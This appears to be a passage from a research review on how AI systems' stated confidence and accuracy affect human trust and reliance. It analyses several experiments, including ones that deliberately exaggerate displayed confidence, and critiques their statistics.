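The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. Participants who saw squirrels labelled as cats understood why the classifier was unsure. The others had to guess, and suggested causes such as lighting, camera angle or breed. However, the difference in understanding was modest, and it was the only significant difference among four questionnaire measures (p = .039). With four independent tests, at least one would be significant by chance about 19% of the time.

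Participants who saw other animals were half a second faster but corrected 0.32 fewer errors per page. Harris and colleagues interpret this as a speed-accuracy trade-off. They suggest that people who understood the errors may have become complacent and scanned less carefully, while harder errors made the others look more closely. They also acknowledge that such a small difference could be spurious.

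None of the green labels were wrong, so complacency about them can't explain the lost accuracy. It must have come from how people handled the five yellow photographs. Some people may have rushed and chosen the wrong item from the menu. This is easier to do when a page includes three kinds of answer than when it has only cats and dogs, since a photograph wrongly labelled "cat" must then be a dog.

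Many participants still checked all 15 photographs. One quickly noticed that only the low-confidence labels were wrong, but didn't trust the classifier and checked everything. Others ignored the borders from the start, and one complained that having to check every box defeated the purpose of the algorithm.

This apparent distrust was partly sensible. The training had told participants to monitor the classifier closely, and a green border meant at least 80% confidence, which, taken literally, allowed up to two errors among the ten green labels on each page. A classifier whose green labels were right 80% of the time would get all ten right on 11% of pages, so one perfect page was weak evidence that green labels were more reliable than that. Two perfect pages in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, so after two, participants had good reason to rely on green.

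Participants also gave up almost nothing by checking. The page stayed up for 18 seconds however quickly they dealt with the yellow borders, and they had no other paid task, unlike participants in Verame and colleagues' handwriting study. A second paid task would show more clearly whether people trust a green border enough not to check it.

The bonuses suggest that participants made some right labels wrong. They lost an average of $1.70, which corresponds to about seven wrong labels over five pages. Only about three of those were errors they failed to correct. The other four were apparently labels with green borders that had been right until participants changed them, which is a clear case of disuse.

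### A real classifier whose confidence did not raise trust

In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues found no such benefit for trust. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and showed 74 people, mostly students, 160 images one at a time. They chose the images so that AlexNet was wrong on half of them, and they cropped and blurred half to make its labels harder to judge. After each label, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, then kept or replaced the label.

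Each person used four displays, for 40 images each:

| Display | Mean trust | Labels accepted | Time per image | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No confidence** | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 s | 7% |
| **Red, yellow or green label** | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 s | 17% |
| **Percentage** | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 s | 26% |
| **Bar graph of the five likeliest labels** | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 s | 50% |

The displays had no significant effect on trust (F = 1.66, p = .18). They had a small overall effect on acceptance, but no two displays differed significantly. By comparison, trust averaged 72 when AlexNet correctly labelled a clear image and 24 when it mislabelled one. Participants took longer with the confidence displays, especially the bar graph, so they probably didn't ignore them. Of the participants, 93% preferred one of the confidence displays to the plain version.

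Ingram and colleagues had predicted that confidence information would raise trust overall. With a classifier that is wrong half the time, though, a matched display should raise trust in the right labels and lower it in the wrong ones, which could leave the average unchanged. But they also found no interaction between the display and AlexNet's accuracy, for either trust or acceptance, so the displays did not measurably help people tell right labels from wrong ones.

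Participants accepted 87% of the right labels and 7% of the wrong ones when the images were clear (d′ of about 2.6), so the confidence displays could have helped only a little. When the images were blurred, they accepted 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones (d′ of about 0.7). The displays could have helped a great deal with these images, but the researchers found no sign that they were more useful than with clear ones.

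Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, attribute Ingram and colleagues' result to the confidence scores shown, which were AlexNet's raw probabilities for each label. Guo and colleagues had shown that such probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Warmsley and colleagues found higher trust with a separately trained confidence signal, though their classifier also used that signal to decide when to ask for help.

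The average figures don't support the simplest version of this explanation, that AlexNet was overconfident. Its average confidence on the four sets of images ranged from 49.5% to 53.6%, according to Ingram's thesis (the journal article misprints the lower figure as 0.5). AlexNet was right on half the images, so its average confidence was between 0.5 points below and 3.6 points above its accuracy. This close match arose partly from how the researchers chose the images, and it doesn't show that AlexNet is well calibrated in general.

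AlexNet's scores could still have been poor at separating right labels from wrong ones, as system A's were despite its perfect match. Warmsley and colleagues found that their own classifier gave right and wrong labels heavily overlapping raw probabilities. If AlexNet did too, participants had little reason to use its scores. The published averages combine right and wrong labels, so they don't show whether AlexNet's scores overlapped this way.

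Ingram and colleagues suggest low reliability as another possible reason, since people may not care how confident a classifier is if it is wrong half the time. Ingram later tested this with classifiers that were right 90% or 60% of the time, and confidence information again did not raise trust. A heatmap of the image areas that most influenced each label did not raise trust either, although people felt they understood the classifier better with it.

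These results may differ from the Air Force results mostly because the tasks were different. Ingram and colleagues' participants looked at one image at a time, with no deadline and no money at stake, and spent about 17 seconds on each. They would have inspected the image whatever the display showed. The Air Force participants had about the same time for 15 photographs, so a border that helped them find an error was worth money.

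Ingram and colleagues compared confidence displays with no display, while the Air Force researchers always showed borders and varied how informative they were. Participants' poor scores with the unreliable, confident classifier could therefore mean that its green borders misled them, or only that they lacked the help that the unconfident classifier's yellow borders gave. Testing a fifth classifier with the same errors but no borders would distinguish between these explanations. If participants did better with it than with the confident classifier, the green borders were doing harm.

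## Overconfident and underconfident advice, and whether people notice

Most advice is harder to check than whether a photograph shows a cat, and users who can't tell which answers are wrong have little chance of noticing that a system is overconfident. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking participants whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% right.

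The first of their two experiments split 126 participants into three equal groups. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one, 70% for another and 80% for the third, and varied by up to 15 points from photograph to photograph. Everyone did ten practice tasks, filled in a questionnaire and then did 30 more tasks, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's answer.

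After the practice tasks, participants had to say whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI (29%) and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one (26%) chose correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most of the others thought the AI was well calibrated.

Participants had no feedback, so they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them. If their errors are independent of the AI's, someone who is right 65% of the time will agree with a 70%-accurate AI on about 51% of the photographs and with an 80%-accurate AI on about 56%. Over ten photographs, that is a difference of about half an agreement. A person would need more than 800 photographs to tell the two AIs apart reliably without feedback, and about 140 with it.

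The three groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly either. Trust in the AI's predictions averaged 5.2 out of 7 with both the matched and the overconfident AI, and 5.0 with the underconfident one. But adoption, the rate at which participants switched to the AI's answer, was 57% with the matched AI, 70% with the overconfident one and 40% with the underconfident one. Overconfidence raised misuse (switching to a wrong answer) from 28% to 41% and left disuse (not switching to a right one) unchanged. Underconfidence raised disuse from 73% to 83% and left misuse about the same.

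The misuse and disuse rates must have different denominators. Disuse seems to be a share of the 21 tasks on which the AI was right, because all six disuse rates from the two experiments correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 882 (21 tasks for each of 42 people). Misuse fits best as the share of a participant's switches that were to a wrong answer.

The disuse rates and accuracy gains show how many answers the average participant changed for better or worse over the 30 tasks. The figures are rounded.

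| AI's average stated confidence | Participants told about the match? | Errors corrected | Right answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| **70%** | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| **80%** | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| **60%** | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| **70%** | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| **80%** | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People with the overconfident AI corrected as many errors as people with the matched one, but gave up more of their own right answers. People with the underconfident AI corrected about two fewer errors but kept slightly more of their right answers. The misuse rate doesn't show this small benefit because these people switched less often overall.

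As a result, accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the matched AI but by only 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Li and colleagues report that misuse and disuse fully explain the smaller gains statistically. This result is almost inevitable, because the gain equals the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers given up.

If participants started at about 65%, they finished at about 77% with the matched AI and 72% with the other two. All three groups would then have outperformed the AI alone, so a ten-point mismatch reduced the AI's benefit but did not make it harmful.

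The size of the effect probably depends on how accurate the participants were. The matched AI's confidence ranged from 55% to 85%, so it sometimes fell below participants' own 65% accuracy, while the overconfident AI's confidence never did. Under the decision rule described earlier, people who were right only 40% of the time alone would have followed all three AIs on almost every photograph, so the mismatch would have made little difference.

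### Why telling people did not repair the mismatch

The second experiment, with another 126 people, added feedback during practice and a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds reading the statement and confirm that they understood it.

About three quarters of the participants with a mismatched AI described it correctly, but they had read the answer ten tasks earlier, so this tested their memory more than their perception.

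The information made people with the overconfident AI more cautious. Adoption fell from 70% in the first experiment to 46%, and misuse fell from 41% to 32%, while disuse rose from 73% to 80%. These participants gave up fewer right answers but also corrected fewer errors, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. For people with the underconfident AI, none of the rates changed significantly.

One reason may be that the statement gave participants the direction of the mismatch but not its size. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, but the real gap was ten points. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a typical stated confidence of 80% would get 60%, below their own 65%, so they would ignore the AI. Subtracting the correct ten points would give 70%, so they would follow it.

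This can't explain what happened with the underconfident AI. In the example, an AI states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. That should have led people to add 20 points and rely on the AI more, but it didn't.

A second reason is that people who knew about a mismatch had good grounds to doubt the AI's confidence scores, but their distrust spread to its predictions. Their trust rating for the predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 for the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one, even though both were as accurate as before. The rating barely changed for the matched AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers as they judge coworkers, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

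Lower trust in the predictions accounts for only part of the disuse, though. Across the second experiment, each one-point drop in trust went with about 4.4 more points of disuse. Trust was 0.6 points lower with the overconfident AI than with the matched one, which would correspond to 2.6 more points of disuse, but the actual difference was 7.7. Perhaps participants who stopped believing the scores had no other way to tell when the AI's answer was better than theirs.

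Li and colleagues recruited participants for the two experiments separately, so differences between their results could partly reflect who took part. For example, 36% of the people warned about the overconfident AI had a master's degree, compared with 12% of those who used it without a warning. Comparisons within the second experiment don't have this problem, and there the matched AI again raised accuracy the most, by 12.5 points, compared with 8.0 for the overconfident AI and 7.0 for the underconfident one.

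These results look less encouraging than some earlier research on automation. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of mine detection, summarises work in which operators who knew how reliable a system was relied on it more appropriately. Operators can act on a reliability figure more easily than on a warning that a system is overconfident. But *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make an AI's stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving reliance or team performance.

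Li and colleagues conclude that the real solution is to calibrate the AI's confidence. A designer who knows that an AI overstates its confidence by ten points can subtract them before users see the number. Users then don't have to make the correction themselves, and they have one less reason to distrust the AI.

### When good and bad matches are mixed

In Li and colleagues' experiments, each person worked with one AI whose average confidence was too low, right or too high. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues instead gave everyone the same mix of advice, with stated confidence that sometimes matched its accuracy and sometimes didn't. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a scripted AI that was right on half of them. Each puzzle had five possible answers, and people in a pilot study got only about 26% right, so the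 advice was worth having. The AI described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident in each recommendation.

Fregosi and colleagues call a recommendation calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The reverse combinations are miscalibrated. Eight of the puzzles had calibrated recommendations, seven had miscalibrated ones and the other five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points from first to final answer on the calibrated cases and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

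They also computed two measures of bias. *Automation bias* covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong:

automation bias = odds(participant ends up wrong) / odds(participant stays right)

*Conservatism bias* covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right:

conservatism bias = odds(participant stays wrong) / odds(participant ends up right)

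For both, 1 means that the good and bad outcomes were equally common, and lower is better.

| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automation bias** | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| **Conservatism bias** | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

People who started with the right answer usually kept it, even when the AI was highly confident in a wrong one. But people who started with a wrong answer usually rejected right advice if the AI was only slightly confident in it. If participants were about as accurate as those in the pilot, they started with a wrong answer roughly three times in four. They therefore had many more chances to lose by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, so underconfidence probably reduced their accuracy more than overconfidence did.

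Automation bias was 0.14 for calibrated cases and 0.46 for miscalibrated ones, the same values as for low-confidence and high-confidence advice, respectively. The values match because wrong advice counts as calibrated whenever its confidence is low, so both comparisons use the same cases. The two comparisons therefore aren't separate evidence that calibration matters.

Defining calibration case by case also departs from the usual meaning. A system that says "80%" and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it still makes 20 fairly confident errors in every 100 answers. Fregosi and colleagues would count those errors as miscalibrated. Their result is about what happens when a confidence label matches or doesn't match whether a particular answer is correct, which is closer to discrimination.

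The published averages also show that the confidence labels were of little use overall. Participants rated the usefulness of each recommendation from 1 to 4, and the mean ratings were 2.48 for high confidence, 1.87 for low confidence, 2.21 for calibrated cases and 2.09 for miscalibrated ones. These means are consistent with each other only if seven of the 15 recommendations had high confidence and eight had low.

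Suppose c of the calibrated recommendations were right. Those c recommendations had high-confidence labels, so the other 7 − c high-confidence labels were on wrong recommendations in the miscalibrated set. The remaining c recommendations in that set were right. Both sets therefore had the same number of right recommendations, and the larger gain on the calibrated cases did not come from better advice. But c of the seven high-confidence recommendations were right, as were c of the eight low-confidence ones. People followed the labels even though the labels were almost no help in deciding which advice to take.

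The fixed order of the puzzles is a more serious weakness. Every participant saw the same puzzle with the same advice and the same label, so the study compares eight puzzles with seven others. The reported margin of error for the 20-point gain (18 to 23 points) doesn't account for differences between puzzles. If the benefit of advice varied from puzzle to puzzle with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two sets this small would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the observed difference of 18 points would be less than two standard errors.

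The first three puzzles had no wrong or miscalibrated advice, because Fregosi and colleagues wanted to avoid early distrust. Good matches were therefore more likely to come while participants were fresh. Rotating the labels between puzzles would solve both problems.

Participants rated calibrated advice as more useful by 0.12 points, without knowing which advice was calibrated. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatches. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because the difference is small and the ratings compare two different sets of puzzles.

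### How trust falls and recovers

People can notice a mismatch more easily if they find out after each answer whether the system was right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study how people respond when they do. Participants saw 60 questions with an AI's answers and stated confidence. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then saw the result.

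In normal operation, the AI was right 70% of the time and showed 45–85% confidence on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this calibrated, although its average confidence was only about 57%. Its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones well. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of the answers correctly, and participants who saw only normal operation managed 89%.

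In one of the other groups, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70–100% confidence, and in another it answered them correctly with 10–40% confidence. In both groups, the AI then worked normally for the remaining 45 questions.

The five confident errors had a lasting effect. Participants who saw them bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw only normal operation, and judged 78% of the answers correctly instead of 89%. Right answers with low confidence reduced bets less, but they reduced winnings almost as much. After the disruption, participants won 4.0 cents per question if they had seen confident errors and 4.2 if they had seen right answers with low confidence, compared with 5.2 without any disruption.

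Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Winnings per question from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| **1** | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| **3** | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| **5** | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| **7** | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
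| **9** | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five such errors, people eventually relearned how to read the AI's confidence and judged its answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet less. About four fifths of their lost winnings after question 40 seems to have come from smaller bets rather than worse judgments, based on multiplying the average bet by the difference between the shares of right and wrong judgments.

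The bets show how sure participants were that they could interpret the AI's confidence. This isn't quite the same as trust in the AI, because participants could bet that it was wrong. The average session took under seven minutes, so the "lasting" effect was measured over about five minutes, during the 45 normal questions after the errors. Days of use might restore people's confidence, or a break might make them forget the errors.

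The damage also spread between subjects. When the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, people's bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected subject and by 0.5 cents on the other. Distrust spread similarly from confidence scores to predictions in Li and colleagues' second experiment. Betting less on both subjects may even be reasonable, since a user cannot know whether the same fault affects both.

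Feedback doesn't always make trust match reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback on their performance while the automation's reliability changed from block to block. Their trust depended on the automation's initial reliability, but it then declined whether reliability was rising or falling. Their performance, however, followed the changes in reliability.

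People may also keep relying on misleading confidence even when they get feedback. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people identify objects in 192 distorted images with help from one of three real classifiers. Participants learned the right answer after every image. With the best classifier, seeing its confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, seeing its confidence lowered the odds by 23%, and people changed their first answers more often.

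The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its scores misled people, though they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy. The display may also have mattered, because the version that showed confidence highlighted several possible answers and the version without it highlighted only one. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, so differences between the people in each group could explain some of the effect.

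### When the announced accuracy is wrong

The first thing users learn about a system is often a single figure for its overall accuracy. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, studied what happens when that figure is false. Their automation was right 75% of the time. They told one group of participants that it was 90% reliable, another that it was 60% reliable, and a third the true figure. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four.

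At first, participants believed what they were told. After the first day, the reliability ratings of the group told that the automation was 90% reliable no longer differed from its true reliability. The group told 60% continued to underestimate it until the end of both experiments. Use of the automation differed little between the groups and generally stayed the same or increased over time.

This seems to conflict with Dhuliawala and colleagues' finding that confident errors harm trust more than hesitant right answers do, but an error is less striking when a 90% claim was about the whole system than when it was about that particular answer. People can gradually lower an estimate that was too high without feeling that any one answer deceived them. An estimate that is too low may last longer because every error seems to confirm it, although Barg-Walkow and Rogers' results don't show whether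 this was the reason.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) created a mismatch between a model's stated accuracy and its accuracy on the cases participants saw, without lying to them. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their mind. In the first experiment, 1,994 people were told either nothing about the model's accuracy or that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies, so all four figures were true. They then chose 40 cases on which all four models made the same predictions.

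People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than other participants. Halfway through, everyone learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variance in switching before this feedback and 1.4% afterwards, so the differences between groups roughly halved. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

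A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's announced accuracy (60% or 90%) and the accuracy people observed (55% or 100%). The announced accuracy still had an effect after people had seen the model get everything right, but it had no significant effect after they had seen it get only 55% right.

The third experiment, with 1,042 people, came closest to varying reliability and stated confidence independently. Yin and colleagues told people the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then showed them an accuracy of 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. In the second half, everyone saw identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people had already heard and seen. Both the announced and the observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model. Unlike in the second experiment, the announcement mattered even when the observed accuracy was 55%, probably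 because the announced figures were further apart (50% and 90%, rather than 60% and 90%).

Yin and colleagues also found that, after the feedback in the first two experiments, people's trust tended to rise when the model had been more accurate than they were, as expected if people judge a system by comparing it with themselves. The exception was a model that had done much worse than its announced accuracy. People seem to have penalised such a model even when it was still more accurate than they were. This analysis was exploratory, but it is some of the more direct evidence that falling short of an announced accuracy reduces trust beyond the effect of poor performance alone.

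A model's stated accuracy may affect reliance more than its confidence in individual answers. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's confidence affected how accurate people believed it to be, but that its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it and how much they said they trusted it. In one analysis, confidence accounted for about 11% of the variance in beliefs about accuracy but at most 0.5% of the variance in how often people followed the model, and the latter effect was not significant.

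That effect on behaviour is much weaker than the one Li and colleagues found with city photographs. Under the decision rule, the difference may come from where the numbers fell relative to people's self-confidence. Li and colleagues later found that people's self-confidence can move towards an AI's confidence.

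## Distorting stated confidence on purpose, and the objections

The experiments described so far treat a mismatch between stated confidence and reliability as a fault. But if people underreact to the confidence figures they see, a false figure might lead them to a better decision than a true one.

### When a false figure gives a better decision

Suppose a system that chooses between two answers is right 75% of the time. Its user is right 65% of the time alone, and mentally halves the distance between any stated confidence and 50%. If the system states an accurate 75%, the user treats it as 62.5%, which is below their own 65%, and rejects advice that would have helped. If the system states 85% instead, the user treats it as 67.5% and accepts the advice, which raises their accuracy from 65% to 75%.

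The same exaggeration harms a user who takes figures at face value and is right 80% of the time alone.

| | System shows 75% (true) | System shows 85% (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Halves the distance, 65% right alone** | Works alone, 65% right | Follows, 75% right |
| **Takes figures at face value, 80% right alone** | Works alone, 80% right | Follows, 75% right |

The first user gains ten points and the second loses five, so the exaggeration raises average accuracy if more than a third of users resemble the first. Only the skilled users who read the display correctly lose accuracy.

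There is also a ceiling. If a user keeps only a fraction k of the distance from 50%, the figure that would feel correct is

shown figure = 50% + (reliability − 50%) / k

With k = 0.5, the system has to show 100% to make its true 75% feel like 75%, and no figure is high enough to convey 90%.

Exaggeration can also cause trouble when mistakes are expensive. If a wrong answer loses four times as much money as a right one earns, acting on the advice is profitable only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. A user who believes the false 85% will act on it and lose money on average.

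### Fitting the distortion to people's behaviour

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data on human behaviour to decide how to exaggerate the AI's confidence. Their participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and how much a person earned. Each task had 32 two-choice questions. Participants placed a pointer on a scale between the two answers, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move their pointer. The AI's position was actually the average response of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

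In data from 246 people, participants moved the pointer only about half the time after seeing the advice. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move it and another to predict how far. They then searched for the display that would produce the best final answers from these simulated people, using the formula

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

where A is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. Raising β to 1 means that the display never shows less than 73%, even when the AI has almost no preference between the answers. The best-fitting β was large. The formula changes only the confidence, never the answer.

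Next, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration increased the benefit of advice on nearly every task. They then tried the same formula on 50 people per task in the United Kingdom. With exaggerated confidence, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. With both countries combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

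The paper also reports a much clearer rise in "correct confidence" (p < 0.0001), but this is a poor measure of judgement. It adds a person's confidence when they are right and subtracts it when they are wrong, so anyone who is right more than half the time can raise their average by becoming more confident about everything, whether or not the extra confidence is justified.

The accuracy gain probably depended on how much better the AI was than its users. The AI was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, while people alone were right on 64% and 71%, so almost any push towards its advice would have helped. Exaggeration helped less on the sarcasm and income tasks, where the AI was right 78% of the time and people 70–73%.

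A further experiment with 100 people supports this explanation. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed some of them the same very high confidence for every painting, so the display no longer indicated which answers were doubtful. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this constant display, 28.5 with the fitted formula and 19.0 with the original confidence. The groups, of only 23 to 28 people each, were too small to distinguish the first two figures. The fitted formula seems to have worked mainly by making people follow the AI more, which a constant figure did just as well.

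This also helps reconcile the result with Li and colleagues' city experiment, in which overconfidence reduced the benefit of advice. The AI in that experiment was only about five points more accurate than people alone, so people had little to gain from following it more often.

Participants also had less information than they could have had. In the original study, the researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate and never showed them which answers were right. If people in the later experiments were told the same figure, it understated the AI's accuracy on paintings and cities, and the exaggerated confidence partly made up for that. Telling them the true accuracy for each task might have achieved some of the same gain honestly.

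Another honest remedy may be to account for what the user knows. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's explanation of why calibrated confidence can fail to help. The user may know things that the AI doesn't, and a confidence figure that ignores this knowledge can be correct on average but wrong for the cases the user can tell apart.

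Suppose an AI shows 70% confidence on each of 100 cases and is right on 70 of them. It is right on 90% of the 50 cases where the user's first impression is confident, and on 50% of the other 50. A user who is right 65% of the time in both groups would follow the AI on every case and get 70 right. If the user reported their confidence first and the AI then showed 90% or 50% accordingly, the user would follow it only in the first group and get 77.5 right on average. Exaggerating the 70% would not change the result, because this user already follows the AI on every case.

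### Correcting for the way people weigh probabilities

The network that forecast rain in Nizri and colleagues' study was also a test of deliberate distortion. The researchers took their correction from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and small ones higher:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

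Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight a person gives it. Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value an international survey had found for people in the United States. They then applied an approximate inverse of this curve to each calibrated probability and showed people the result, so that the weight people gave it would match the original probability.

| Calibrated probability | Weight if shown unchanged | Figure shown after the correction |
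|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 17% | 5% |
| **20%** | 25% | 13% |
| **50%** | 46% | 56% |
| **80%** | 68% | 94% |
| **90%** | 79% | 99.8% |

The values in the last two rows are more exaggerated than the theory requires. An exact inverse would show about 91% for a true 80%, and 97% for a true 90%. The approximation is accurate to within a percentage point on average, but its errors are largest at the top of the scale, where it shows a forecast that is wrong one time in ten as nearly certain.

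The rain study showed each of five displays to 30 people. A second study showed each display to 35 people, who acted as loan officers and earned or lost up to 10 cents per decision. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw a forecast of whether the borrower would repay it, and could then change their rating.

In both studies, people's decisions correlated most strongly with the predictions when the display was calibrated and then corrected. Calibration alone made little difference. In the 2026 conference version, Nizri and colleagues report a significant improvement over every uncorrected display.

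A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The correction moves most figures towards 0% or 100%, and a wider spread of figures can raise a correlation by itself. For example, if people's ratings correlate at 0.70 with the figures they see, spreading the figures 25% further apart raises the correlation to about 0.77, provided people respond to each percentage point as before. The group with random outcomes saw similarly spread figures, so comparing against that group doesn't reveal how much of the advantage over the merely calibrated display came from the spread. Comparing the loan officers' earnings would have been a more direct test of their decisions.

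Trust ratings were similar for all the displays with real outcomes. If a false figure can change what people do without changing how much they say they trust the system, a designer can't rely on a trust questionnaire to find out whether the display has misled people.

### Systems that respond to the user's trust

A fixed distortion pushes everyone's trust the same way. Some researchers have built systems that estimate whether a person trusts the machine too much or too little, then change what the machine communicates.

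Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, infer overtrust from behaviour. Their system assumes that someone who hands a task to the machine believes the machine is better at it than they are. If the person is better, the choice counts as overtrust.

Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and decided at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes or to inspect the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. The researchers told participants that people were right about 75% of the time.

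After the weather turned bad, the system gave a cue if the participant chose the drone and had also chosen it at one or more of the previous two checkpoints. Different groups got a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea".

| Cue | Inspected manually, good weather | Inspected manually, bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15% | 22% |
| **Warning sign** | 11% | 37% |
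| **Falling tone** | 20% | 42% |
| **Cartoon drone** | 20% | 37% |
| **Written message** | 17% | 63% |

All four groups with cues significantly changed their behaviour, but the 28 people without a cue did not, even though the indicator showed the drop in reliability. The written message also improved people's ability to tell potholes from clear road (d′ was 0.92, compared with 0.38 without a cue). Accuracy was 72% with the message and 60% without it, but the accuracy differences between the five groups were not significant.

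The message may have worked as an instruction, since people could obey it without revising their view of the drone. The system also needed information that people were better than the drone in bad weather, a difference the researchers had arranged. Of the 194 people who joined, 78 flew off course and never finished, so the results describe the more capable participants.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) estimate trust and workload, and vary how much information a robot provides. In their online game, a robot scouted buildings for gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. It gave its recommendation alone, with a bar showing the danger its sensors had detected, or with the bar and seven thermal images.

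The researchers fitted a model to 196 people's choices and response times, taking agreement with the robot as a sign of trust and slow responses as a sign of high workload. They then used the model to choose the amount of information that should best balance good decisions with quick ones.

In tests with another 197 people, always showing the images led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between the fullest and barest displays on both measures, so they let a designer trade some decision quality for speed.

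The game also shows why agreement is a poor measure of well-placed trust. When the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance they were present. The average time with light armour was then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Without further evidence, a person who understood the robot's reliability perfectly should have rejected every recommendation of light armour, which would have counted as low trust in the model.

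In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley and colleagues tested a closed-loop image classifier that decides when to ask for help. Before each of 50 images, it displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. Two versions were each 80% accurate. One used its ordinary label probabilities as its confidence, and the other used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was right.

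In the first round, eight people each worked with both versions. They reported 34% more trust in the version with trained confidence. With that version, team accuracy was 95% rather than 90%, and people took over unnecessarily 4.1 times per session rather than 9.4. They also let 2.4 errors through rather than 4.8. In a second round with eight more people, the system predicted their trust and willingness to help, and trust was 52% higher with the trained confidence.

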